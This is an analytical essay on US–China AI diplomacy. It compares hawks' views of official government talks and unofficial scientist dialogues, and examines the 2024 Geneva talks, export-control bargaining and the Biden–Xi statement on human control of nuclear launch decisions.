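# China hawks who accept official US–China AI talks but distrust dialogues between scientists

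## Official talks, unofficial dialogues and the hawks who separate them

Americans and Chinese discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence mainly in talks between their governments and in private meetings of scientists, policy experts and retired officials. Some Americans who take a hard line on China accept the government talks but object to the private meetings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent appeared to take both positions in the spring of 2026. In late April he attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for inviting Chinese scientists to a panel on AI at the Capitol, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. About two weeks later he announced AI talks with Beijing, as Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026).

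A China hawk here means someone who sees China mainly as a strategic rival and favours pressure over accommodation. In AI, the main form of pressure is export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. Kuntz (2024), in *Who's Afraid of the PRC?*, traces the hawks' rise to grievances including a Chinese cyberattack on the US government's personnel office, the theft of American companies' intellectual property and Chinese provocations in the South China Sea. Both parties now share much of this outlook. The first Trump administration began the controls and the Biden administration tightened them. Kuntz, a critic of the movement, complains that hawks rarely explain in detail what they fear from a China equipped with AI. Arguments about particular meetings are therefore useful, because a hawk who objects to one has to name a danger.

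### The channels

Diplomats sort such meetings by "track". In official talks, or Track 1, government officials speak for their states. In unofficial dialogues, or Track 2, private experts and former officials meet, and nothing they agree on commits a government. Track 1.5 meetings are also unofficial, but some serving officials attend in a private capacity.

In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), former US official R. David Edelman gave the usual argument for holding meetings that can't commit anyone. He takes part in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Edelman accepted that such a dialogue is limited because "we are not the government," but he argued that serving officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies of every question. Outsiders do, and they can try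 out ideas while governments keep "total deniability" about the results.

Participants vary considerably from one unofficial dialogue to another. Policy experts and retired officials fill the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings, which began in 2019. *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (DefenseScoop, 2024) gives an inside account of another series with similar participants. One American member was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The early sessions covered what each side means by an autonomous weapon, then a voluntary code of conduct, then standards for testing military AI. In one role-play, a faulty algorithm causes a weapon from one invented country to kill a pilot from another. The players found that nobody would believe the explanation. According to an American participant, this persuaded the Chinese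 side that agreeing on broad principles was not enough.

This series stayed close to government. The American team met Pentagon officials before flying to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. The same participant, who spoke anonymously, believed that AI would probably not have reached the agenda of the November 2023 Biden–Xi summit without Track 2 work. The participant was assessing their own work, but Tech Policy Press also credits the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings with helping to prepare the first official AI talks. The labels are also applied loosely. The participant recalled a provocative remark by "a Chinese official" at one session, which sounds more like Track 1.5.

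In a scientist-led dialogue, researchers convene the meeting or are its main participants. The best-known example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua started in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The Safe AI Forum, an independent organisation, runs the series, which had met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London by June 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In London the participants signed a public statement urging states to act together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that groups with very little technical skill would within a year gain some of the hacking abilities of a state.

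A hawk has reason to treat the two kinds of dialogue differently. Retired officials have learned over their careers what not to disclose, and they can report back to old colleagues. Researchers know more about how AI systems work, so they have more to give away. The Safe AI Forum's series also ends in public statements, while Shanahan's group took its drafts to the Pentagon. The two kinds overlap, however. According to IT-Online, the governance experts at the 2024 Venice meeting included Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who later sat on Sanders's panel.

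Sanders's panel doesn't fit the Track 2 label well, because it was a public event rather than the closed, deniable discussion that Edelman defends. Someone could object to the panel without objecting to a private meeting of the same people.

### Who accepts which channel

A person can accept both official talks and unofficial dialogues, only official talks, only unofficial dialogues, or neither. Identifying someone's position requires knowing their view of each channel, and most of the Americans who spoke up in the spring of 2026 gave their view of only one.

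The three senators Semafor quoted after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May are typical. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former State Department officer, was "not opposed" to a government dialogue but wanted to see the details. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the administration and hoped that talks would settle the "parameters" for an international agreement. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. They were asked about official talks, and none mentioned unofficial ones, so we cannot infer Lankford's view of meetings between scientists or conclude that Blumenthal opposes both kinds of dialogue.

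Chris McGuire led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he makes a hawkish case for narrow official talks alongside much tighter export controls, but does not discuss private dialogue.

Fox News quoted criticism of Sanders's panel from Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, and Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican. Senator Dave McCormick called the event "crazy" in an interview with Fox. None of these remarks addressed government talks, though Sobolik's statement that Americans shouldn't "partner with foreign adversaries" in discussing AI's harms could be stretched to cover diplomats as well.

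People who accept both channels are much easier to identify because they tend to say so. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, Sanders welcomed the official talks and asked the two presidents to let top scientists share technical information. He had already defended his panel by telling reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down with each other, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

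| Stance | Who fits it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both | Sanders, Edelman, Shanahan | Strong: each has backed both channels |
| Official only | Bessent, tentatively | Weak: inferred from separate remarks |
| Unofficial only | No clear example | – |
| Neither | No clear example | – |
| Favour or are open to official talks; view of unofficial dialogue unknown | Lankford, Kim, McGuire | Strong for official talks only |
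| Wary of official talks; view of unofficial dialogue unknown | Blumenthal | Strong for official talks only |
| Object to Sanders's panel; view of official talks unknown | Sobolik, Harrigan, McCormick | Strong for that one event |

There is thus little evidence that China hawks hold the official-only stance. No prominent hawk appears to have said outright that governments should discuss AI with China but scientists should not, though someone may have said so less publicly. Ryan Hass, who ran China policy in the Obama White House and is now at Brookings, said in the podcast with Edelman that he had met scepticism about Track 2 both inside government and after leaving it. He named nobody, and the sceptics he described doubted whether private experts could achieve anything, which is a milder view than believing that they do harm.

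Bessent comes closest, but even his remarks allow another reading. He complained about the panel that foreigners were telling the United States how to regulate AI, and that the danger was any other country setting the global standard. When he announced the talks, he said that he did not think they would be happening if China were ahead, and that Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the outcome and spread them to the world. Both statements fit the principle that the United States should write the rules. That principle concerns which country prevails, so it does not neatly separate official from unofficial channels. It would allow a private meeting at which American experts pressed American testing standards on Chinese colleagues, which is roughly what Shanahan's group was trying to do, and it would rule out official talks in which China had the stronger position.

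The official-only position, then, is largely a reconstruction. Hawks and China specialists do make the arguments that would support it, but different people make them on different occasions. The important question is whether those arguments together imply that unofficial dialogue is more dangerous than official talks.

### Five reasons to prefer the official channel

1. Only governments have a mandate, so private experts cannot promise anything on their country's behalf or hold the other side to its word.
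2. Officials can use leverage, such as export controls, to make China take an agreement seriously.
3. Private experts may leak know-how that helps China build more capable AI.
4. Chinese participants serve their state, whatever their titles, so a meeting that is private on the American side may not be private on the Chinese side.
5. Such meetings can sway US opinion, and through it US policy, in Beijing's favour.

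Nobody seriously disputes the facts behind the mandate argument. Edelman accepts them and counts them as an advantage, because any government can drop an idea without embarrassment if no government has endorsed it. The disagreement is over whether an unauthorised conversation is merely weak or does harm, for instance by leading Beijing to mistake a professor's opinion for an American offer.

McGuire has the most developed version of the leverage argument. He believes that Beijing wants AI safety talks mainly as a way to get technology, because it fears falling further behind the United States more than it fears terrorists with dangerous models. He estimates that China was about eight months behind in May 2026 and that much tighter export controls could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months. In his view, a China that far behind would see American systems as a serious threat and would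 accept limits on its own systems in order to limit them. It would also be more likely to keep its promises, since it would expect the United States to detect cheating and retaliate. McGuire therefore wants any dialogue to cover only safety, while the United States keeps tightening export controls and leaves them off the agenda. A narrow agenda also has support beyond the hawks, including from a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) that recommends limiting talks to extreme risks and starting with how to test models for them.

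Only a government can carry out McGuire's programme, which is a good reason to hold official talks but a much weaker reason to oppose unofficial ones. Professors can neither tighten chip controls nor trade them away, so they cannot make the concession on chips that McGuire fears from a badly run negotiation.

The leakage argument applies more directly to scientists. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, divide the worry into two. The first is "proliferation", which is spreading information about how to build AI with offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) abilities. The second is "unintended capabilities disclosure", which is revealing, against a government's wishes, how strong its country's AI already is.

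Sharing safety research also carries the first danger, because some of it makes AI more useful. Guest and Williams's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its later behaviour. A developer who learns it gets a system that is easier to control and, for the same reason, a better product or a better weapon. Participants can disclose information on purpose, to build trust, or by accident, when a conversation about research priorities shows what a company can already do. A rival could then target the weak points, or act more boldly because it no longer has to guess.

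Guest and Williams do not conclude that the meetings should stop. They list topics they consider fairly safe, including risk assessments before a model's release, "red lines" that no developer should cross, lessons from national regulation, and technical safety methods that add little to a system's general ability. The list addresses concerns about the agenda, but they explicitly leave out the possibility that attending a meeting exposes someone to espionage. DefenseScoop's anonymous participant said that every session surely included somebody whose job was to collect information on the Americans, and that this was fine because "we actually want to impart information." That attitude is reasonable for a retired official with a prepared message, but less reassuring if the American participant works on unreleased models.

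The claim that Chinese participants serve their state draws on broader literature about Chinese influence abroad. The Bulwark's *China's Influence Operations in the U.S. Demand Closer Scrutiny* cites a bipartisan working group at the Hoover Institution, which concluded in 2018 that Beijing had given all of China's "exchange" organisations a political mission. The finding concerns organisations that exist to manage foreign contacts. How far it applies to university computer scientists probably varies from one scientist to the next.

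A related concern is that the dialogues could become part of a Chinese influence operation, an organised effort by the state to shape American opinion, often while hiding its role. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Battling for Overseas Hearts and Minds* (2023) counts foreign academic institutions among Beijing's major targets and finds that the proxies who advance its aims abroad often do so unwittingly. If so, an American scientist could act in good faith and still serve those aims. The transcript of a June 2026 hearing at the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) contains a similar warning that seemingly harmless academic and cultural partnerships can become channels for collecting information and finding people open to influence.

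Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, applies the argument to Sanders's panel. He connects the panel with covert campaigns that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had reported a week earlier. In one campaign, users in China had generated social media posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Rosen thinks these campaigns make Sanders's decision to host the two scholars look worse. He also reports that the posts seem to have had little effect. He offers no evidence that the people behind them had any part in the panel, where the Chinese guests spoke publicly under their own names.

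## The Geneva talks of May 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, for their governments' first formal talks on AI. Hawks and moderates both cite the meeting as evidence of how Beijing behaves when Washington raises safety, which makes it a good test of the leverage argument. The meeting is awkward for anyone who trusts official talks more than private ones, because China used it to attack American chip controls, as hawks fear it will do in conversations about safety.

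### From Woodside to Geneva

The talks followed from the November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, where Presidents Biden and Xi both said their countries needed to address the risks of advanced AI (White House, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, came away believing that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, were sincere. He told the Los Angeles Times that they accepted the need for some cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans did (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Five months after the summit, Wang and Secretary of State Antony Blinken agreed in Beijing to hold the talks (Martina and Hunnicutt, *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*).

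Four days before the meeting, US officials told reporters that they had ruled out technical collaboration and joint research on advanced AI. One added that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation," according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Those policies included the export controls, which the administration had revised several times in the previous eighteen months. The officials wanted to exchange views on technical risks and tell China their concerns directly, but they did not expect an agreement. One of them placed the talks in the tradition of Cold War efforts with the Soviet Union to prevent nuclear war, as Radio Free Asia reported in *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*.

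Two policy officials led the American team: Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. The Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls, also sent people. Yang Tao, a diplomat who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team. His team included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

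### Two accounts of one meeting

Each government published its own summary of the meeting the next day. In its summary, the White House (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and stressed that AI systems should be safe, secure and trustworthy. It also reported that the United States had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, but did not specify the misuse or mention export controls.

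According to a translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs, the Chinese foreign ministry reported that China had taken a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure" in AI. The ministry also said that China wanted the United Nations to lead global governance of AI. Keaten and Chan observed in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024) that this plan could sideline the United States. Both governments acknowledged that AI brings risks as well as opportunities. Neither announced an agreement or a date for a second meeting.

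People who attended have since described less balanced talks than the readouts suggest. Four of them told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. According to McGuire, the United States sent leading technical experts to explain where the two countries shared the greatest risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chips.

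Calling Yang's delegation "diplomats" is a simplification, because it included the ministries that oversee Chinese science and industry. The list doesn't show, though, whether those ministries sent anyone who understood the technology or whether those people spoke. The commentators who describe the mismatch by name are also former American officials or scholars at Washington think tanks. Still, the Chinese readout confirms the central point, that China raised the restrictions at a meeting the Americans had reserved for risk and safety.

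China's reasons are harder to establish, and much of the later argument depends on them. Sullivan thinks that Chinese officials found the extreme risks "a bit abstract". He thinks they were less preoccupied than Americans with building AI that matches human abilities across the board, so losing control of such a system seemed a remote danger. He also says that they tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts this professed lack of interest. He points out that leading Chinese developers have complained openly about their shortage of computing power, which suggests to him that they would be competing at the frontier if they could.

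If Sullivan is right, Chinese officials might behave differently once they take the risks seriously. But if their indifference was tactical, better briefings won't help, and Washington would have to change what Beijing stands to gain.

### McGuire's case for maximum pressure

McGuire takes the second view. Shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he published a proposal to combine a dialogue limited to safety with a "maximum pressure" campaign on export controls.

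Chinese companies and leaders have said repeatedly that the chip controls are the biggest single constraint on the country's AI development, so McGuire argues that they have good reason to bring the controls up whenever Americans will listen. He sees safety dialogues as one of several ways Beijing hopes to catch up, along with smuggling chips and "distillation", in which a developer copies much of a rival model's ability by training on its answers. He regards the Geneva talks as the clearest example of Beijing using a safety dialogue for this purpose.

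McGuire expects Beijing to view any limit on its AI as arms control. Prominent strategists in China's army call arms control a "struggle" in which the strongest states defend their existing lead, and they argue that the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions to Washington. McGuire adds that China has a poor record of keeping its arms-control commitments. He gives no example of a breach, so this claim rests on his authority as a former State Department specialist in arms control with Russia.

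McGuire also has a historical explanation for China's attitude. He writes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 brought their countries close to war. Within nine months they had signed an agreement to set up a hotline and a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Chinese leaders never went through a comparable crisis, so he thinks they lack the fear that made the superpowers bargain seriously. He does not regard the statement of November 2024, in which Biden and Xi agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as a model for harder agreements. He argues that nuclear launch is probably the only military matter on which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

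In McGuire's account, this leaves Washington with three ways to change Beijing's attitude, and he considers only the third responsible. It could loosen the controls and hope that a stronger China would keep its word. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to do what the missile crisis did. Or it could widen its lead until China wanted limits on American systems badly enough to accept limits on its own.

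NIST, the US standards agency, found that DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, trailed the leading American models by about eight months, which lends some support to McGuire's estimate of the present lead. His hope of stretching that lead to eighteen or twenty-four months rests largely on computing power. In May 2026 he expected China to produce only about 2 percent as much computing power for AI that year as US firms. That figure excludes the American chips that Chinese companies buy, rent through cloud services abroad or smuggle in, and McGuire wants to close these loopholes.

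The projection of eighteen to twenty-four months is much less certain than the figure of eight, because it assumes that the government can close the loopholes and that Chinese developers won't find ways to do more with less. McGuire says that an agreement with China would be impossible to verify today. He argues that Beijing would comply for fear of being caught, but this depends on superior American AI being able to detect cheating. He doesn't explain how a better model could be used to discover what a Chinese laboratory was training in secret. Unless it could, China's promise would be little easier to check than it is now. The United States also might not accept even the "modest constraints" he envisages once it had a two-year lead and less to fear from China.

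Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, offered one answer to that last doubt in a policy memo of May 2026. According to Domino Theory, the company argued that a narrow gap between the two countries pushes companies on both sides to release products faster and makes both governments reluctant to regulate, while a wide American lead would give Americans time to be careful. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA Group, replied that a strategy which publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical safety talks harder to hold. Both could be right, since pressure on China could give the United States more room to be cautious at home while making China less willing to discuss safety with it.

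### Talks without a bargain

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander think McGuire is misled by the comparison with arms control. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, which they wrote for Brookings in July 2026, proposes an exchange in which neither side gives anything up. Specialists from government agencies in both countries would meet regularly and compare how they test models for a short list of dangers, such as help with hacking or with biological weapons. They could also discuss errors that might damage critical infrastructure, and how to reduce each risk. Formal limits might come later, if the meetings built a minimum of trust.

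MacCarthy and Schonander disagree with McGuire less than it first appears. They present him as wanting the dialogue to produce constraints on both countries' AI, but he wrote that Trump should not try to reach an agreement in Beijing, only to create the conditions for one later. All three want to keep export controls off the agenda, and MacCarthy and Schonander say that China hawks who favour tighter controls can support their kind of exchange. They disagree with McGuire about the purpose of the talks. He eventually wants to use America's lead to obtain limits, whereas they warn against using safety discussions to hold back Chinese models at all.

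Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment also prefers a narrow agenda. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he accepts the American account of Geneva but thinks conditions have changed since. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for instance, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. If Chinese institutions now measure these dangers themselves, their government has less reason to dismiss them as theoretical. This favours Sullivan's explanation of the Geneva failure over McGuire's but doesn't settle the matter, since a government can take a risk seriously and still use talks about it to seek chips.

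Chinese experts who support safety talks sometimes connect safety with restrictions on technology. In May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai called for the two countries to exchange methods of testing models and reports of safety incidents. She also warned that "AI security" should not become an all-purpose reason to restrict civilian AI, cloud services or scientific exchange, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. An American hawk could read her warning as a repeat of China's approach at Geneva. But a sincere Chinese supporter of safety work might say the same thing if she suspected that Washington's interest in safety was partly a wish to stay ahead.

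Leverage matters much less if the talks involve no bargain. A government would adopt a better test for dangerous abilities to protect its own country, whatever the other side did. Matt Sheehan, also of the Carnegie Endowment, calls this "AI safety in parallel". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he expects each country to make the important decisions itself and wants the two to share information about emerging threats and good ways to deal with them. He would use the government dialogue for this and, on less sensitive subjects, Track 2 meetings too. Private experts' inability to bargain would matter little under this approach.

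Better official talks would, however, carry some of the same risks as dialogues between scientists. To fix the Geneva mismatch, MacCarthy and Schonander would send senior officials together with technical experts, and Singer wants the government to work closely with the companies that build the most advanced models. But experts who know enough to discuss testing usefully also know things worth stealing. Singer would therefore forbid them to explain how they get models to disclose sensitive data, or to share specialist biological knowledge. Sheehan suggests as a rule of thumb that a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. Nobody can measure the two effects that precisely in practice, but officials could still use the rule as a rough guide to what to share, and so could scientists in a private meeting.

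### Chips for safety

Hawks most fear a bargain known as "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures in return. Singer says Washington rejected such a deal in 2024 and should reject it again.

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and a colleague of McGuire's at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks it would be "worth considering" loosening the controls if China agreed in return to review models before release and keep dangerous ones private. He told The Wire China in May 2026 that the most likely danger comes from criminals and terrorists. Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, so such people could get a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, soon after it was built. He estimated that the controls had left China only about six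 months behind. He would not give them up unilaterally, and he is not sure that China would agree to the trade.

Mallaby, like McGuire, draws on the Cold War, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. The United States made deals with the Soviet Union under Nikita Khrushchev, who was not reliable and had stationed missiles in Cuba. One of Mallaby's examples, the International Atomic Energy Agency, dates by his account from 1956, six years before the missile crisis. That is hard to reconcile with McGuire's claim that nothing of substance came before the crisis. McGuire could answer that the agency mostly restrained countries other than the two superpowers, whereas he is asking China to restrain itself.

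The objections to the bargain are nevertheless strong. Sheehan argues that making AI safe takes a sustained effort by people who want to succeed, and that a government won't make that effort as a half-hearted concession to another. If Chinese officials only want to talk about chips, he says, the Americans should walk away. Another objection is that the United States could not take back chips it had already delivered if China quietly stopped carrying out its safety measures, and Washington would have trouble noticing that it had stopped.

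### Whether officials were better placed to refuse

Before the Geneva talks, the Americans announced that export controls were not negotiable. Chinese officials complained about the controls anyway, and the Biden administration did not trade them away. Refusing would have been harder for scientists in at least one respect. Government delegates can repeat a position that several departments have already agreed on, but an American researcher at a private meeting has no such instructions and may personally think the controls are a mistake.

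Yet leverage did not make the Chinese delegation engage with the Americans' concerns. Washington had already imposed sweeping controls and tightened them several times, and the meeting ended up being about those controls. McGuire would presumably answer that loopholes made the pressure too weak. He may be right, but then Geneva shows only that officials with leverage can say no, and it can't be used as evidence that leverage works.

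Saying no also left them with little to show for the meeting. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that Geneva produced no significant results, though he says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. Formal discussion of AI risks then lapsed for about two years. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. Within a week of the Geneva meeting, RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies, had warned that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks, and concluded that other platforms would remain important. Sullivan considers Track 2 discussions valuable and wants them to continue, but sees no substitute for direct contact between governments.

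Shanahan's group held an unofficial meeting with a more technical agenda in Thailand the same week. Its American members hoped to finish proposed standards for testing military AI, according to DefenseScoop. The group was also working on how one country could trust another's investigation of a fatal accident involving an AI weapon. The participants gave their interviews before the meeting, so we don't know whether they also ended up discussing chips. But these experts had been meeting for years, and neither side could have won a concession on export controls by raising the subject.

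Officials, by contrast, can make concessions, and the following year they did. In August 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) wrote that this turned export controls into "something like a bargaining chip", and quoted Bessent suggesting that the government might extend the model to other industries. Matt Pottinger, an architect of the first Trump administration's China policy, had just signed an open letter calling the lifting of controls on one of those chips, Nvidia's H20, a "strategic misstep", according to Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025). In December Trump announced that companies could sell more powerful chips if the government received a 25 percent share, and said he had discussed the arrangement with Xi, according to FDD's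 *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025).

In both deals the United States asked for money and received no safety commitments, so neither traded chips for safety. That gives a hawk little reassurance, because the official channel protects the controls only while the officials in it want to keep them, and bringing AI into wider economic negotiations gives them more to trade. The AI dialogue resumed in September 2026 during consultations on trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A hawk can reply that officials are at least accountable. Pottinger could protest against a decision that the government had announced, and members of Congress could try to reverse it by law.

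Private contact threatens the controls more slowly, by changing the minds of people who shape the American debate. Mallaby publicly supported the controls in January 2023. Three years later he spent eight days in China promoting a book, had about thirty conversations about AI, and was surprised by how often people raised safety without prompting. Back home, he argued in the New York Times that the controls had failed. He also reports that his translator cautioned him that the Communist Party showed little willingness to do anything but accelerate. Mallaby was on a book tour, but a scientist returning from a Track 2 dialogue could make the same argument, and American officials could not keep it out of the debate at home as they had kept it off the agenda in Geneva.

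## The November 2024 statement on nuclear launch decisions

Six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. American hawks have little reason to object to that. But some Americans who take part in unofficial dialogues say their meetings made the agreement possible. If they are right, the agreement is awkward for hawks who accept only official talks, because dialogues they distrust helped produce it.

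### What the presidents agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi signed no joint text when they met on November 16, 2024. Their agreement consists of a short passage in each government's summary of the meeting. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says both leaders endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses the same wording. The Chinese-language summary, which Han and Yang reported for the state news agency Xinhua, also refers to keeping the decision under human control. Neither English sentence mentions AI, but the paragraph around it is about AI in both summaries.

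The summaries differed more on other military uses of AI. According to the American summary, both leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner." The first Chinese summary left this out, along with a line about addressing the risks of AI systems. Less than four hours later, a spokesperson's fuller account, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), included both points, so the omission probably did not reflect a disagreement.

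The decision to use nuclear weapons is one step in a longer process. Sensors first detect a possible attack, and people or software judge whether it is real. Military staff prepare options and choose targets. Once a leader decides, a command system carries the order to the forces. According to Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*, both countries' militaries are developing systems that use AI in sensors, data management, and command and control.

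The Lima sentence doesn't restrict any of this. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles would still have made the decision personally. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes an accord to keep AI out of nuclear "command and control", a much broader promise than either government published.

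A broader promise would also have been harder to obtain. Three months before Lima, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that AI could get caught up in older nuclear disputes if governments discussed it in their existing forums. A state might refuse to discuss its command systems until it received security guarantees, such as cuts in the other side's missiles or bombers. Russia, for example, had already repeatedly refused arms-control talks with the United States, saying it could not separate them from other matters, including the war in Ukraine. A single sentence about who makes the final decision gave China little room for such demands.

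The statement does not bind either country. In November 2023, when newspapers were predicting a "ban" on AI in nuclear command, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that experts doubted that "ban" was the right word. Neither country had shown it was willing to accept a binding restriction on its use of AI, and American law arguably prevents a president from agreeing to one without Congress. After the Lima meeting, reporters asked Sullivan whether the incoming Trump administration had given any assurance that it would carry out the agreement. "No, obviously not," he replied, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

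Neither country can check that the other is keeping its word. Sullivan has since written that missiles and warheads can be counted because they have detectable signatures, but that algorithms are much harder to count and their abilities even harder to discern. A promise about who makes a decision is especially hard to verify. Inspectors might find an officer at every console and still not know whether the software could launch a weapon without one, and a government could later remove the officer's control by updating the software.

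The two governments also left open what the promise requires in practice. In May 2026, about eighteen months after the statement, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed handing the subject to working-level experts who could settle what implementation means "in concrete terms" (*Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI*).

### Why a hawk can accept it

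The statement did not require the United States to give up any capability it wanted. A month before Lima, the Biden administration had put its own explicit prohibition in a national security memo, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Biden was therefore asking Xi to endorse a rule that Washington already intended to follow.

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither government's decision to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch decisions depended on the other's. Each thought the policy was wise for its own reasons, and they negotiated only when and where to announce it.

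The usual worry about Chinese cheating doesn't apply to the statement. Stokes and Remler concede that China has a poor record of keeping agreements with the United States, citing a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. A hawk who expects China to break its word would normally fear that the United States will hold back while China doesn't. But the United States didn't want to let a machine launch its missiles, so it gave up nothing in Lima. If China secretly automated its own launch decisions, the world would become more dangerous, but no more so than without the statement. The main remaining risk is that American planners might come to rely on a promise they couldn't check.

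McGuire doubts that the statement offers a model for harder agreements, but even he calls it "a sensible and important step" because it keeps AI out of the most consequential decision any leader can make. MacCarthy and Schonander treat it as a model for much less ambitious arrangements, in which each government announces a policy it already favours. The two views are compatible, since a statement can be easy to copy where both countries already agree but useless as a guide to limits that one of them doesn't want.

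If each country would have kept humans in charge anyway, the statement's value is mostly diplomatic. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was concerned that two nuclear powers with advanced AI had been unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces," and he wanted to begin with a basic principle and build from there. He later described the statement to the Los Angeles Times as "a breaking of the seal." Its diplomatic value depends on a second agreement following the first. Stokes and Remler suggest conventional weapons as the next subject, for instance what should happen if an autonomous drone ship from one country collides with one from the other.

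Xi complained about American export controls in Lima, as Chinese officials had in Geneva. Biden defended the controls, and Sullivan said the administration would urge its successors to keep them. Unlike in Geneva, the two sides still reached an agreement, the sentence on nuclear launch decisions. This bears on the hawks' fear of bargaining, because it shows that Chinese officials could protest about chips without making progress on other subjects depend on the dispute, at least when they gave up little and diplomats had prepared the wording in advance.

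### The official negotiation

Sullivan announced the American aim in a June 2023 speech, more than a year before Lima. He wanted a global accord barring AI programs from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. In November 2023 the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads and in autonomous weapons. They met at Woodside a few days later and agreed to talk about AI risks, but made no nuclear pledge. By May 2024 American officials were publicly asking Beijing for one, according to Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms*.

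Officials from the time remember a slow negotiation. Sullivan has written that the sentence took more than a year, but in a February 2026 interview, PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), he said "nearly a year". Stokes and Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department for part of that time, mention "a year of grinding diplomacy". The differences may depend on whether the count starts before or after Woodside.

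Sullivan attributes the delay to Russia as well as to the usual Chinese suspicion of American proposals. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so if China agreed with the United States, it would visibly differ from Russia's position. China had also resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months, according to GZERO Media.

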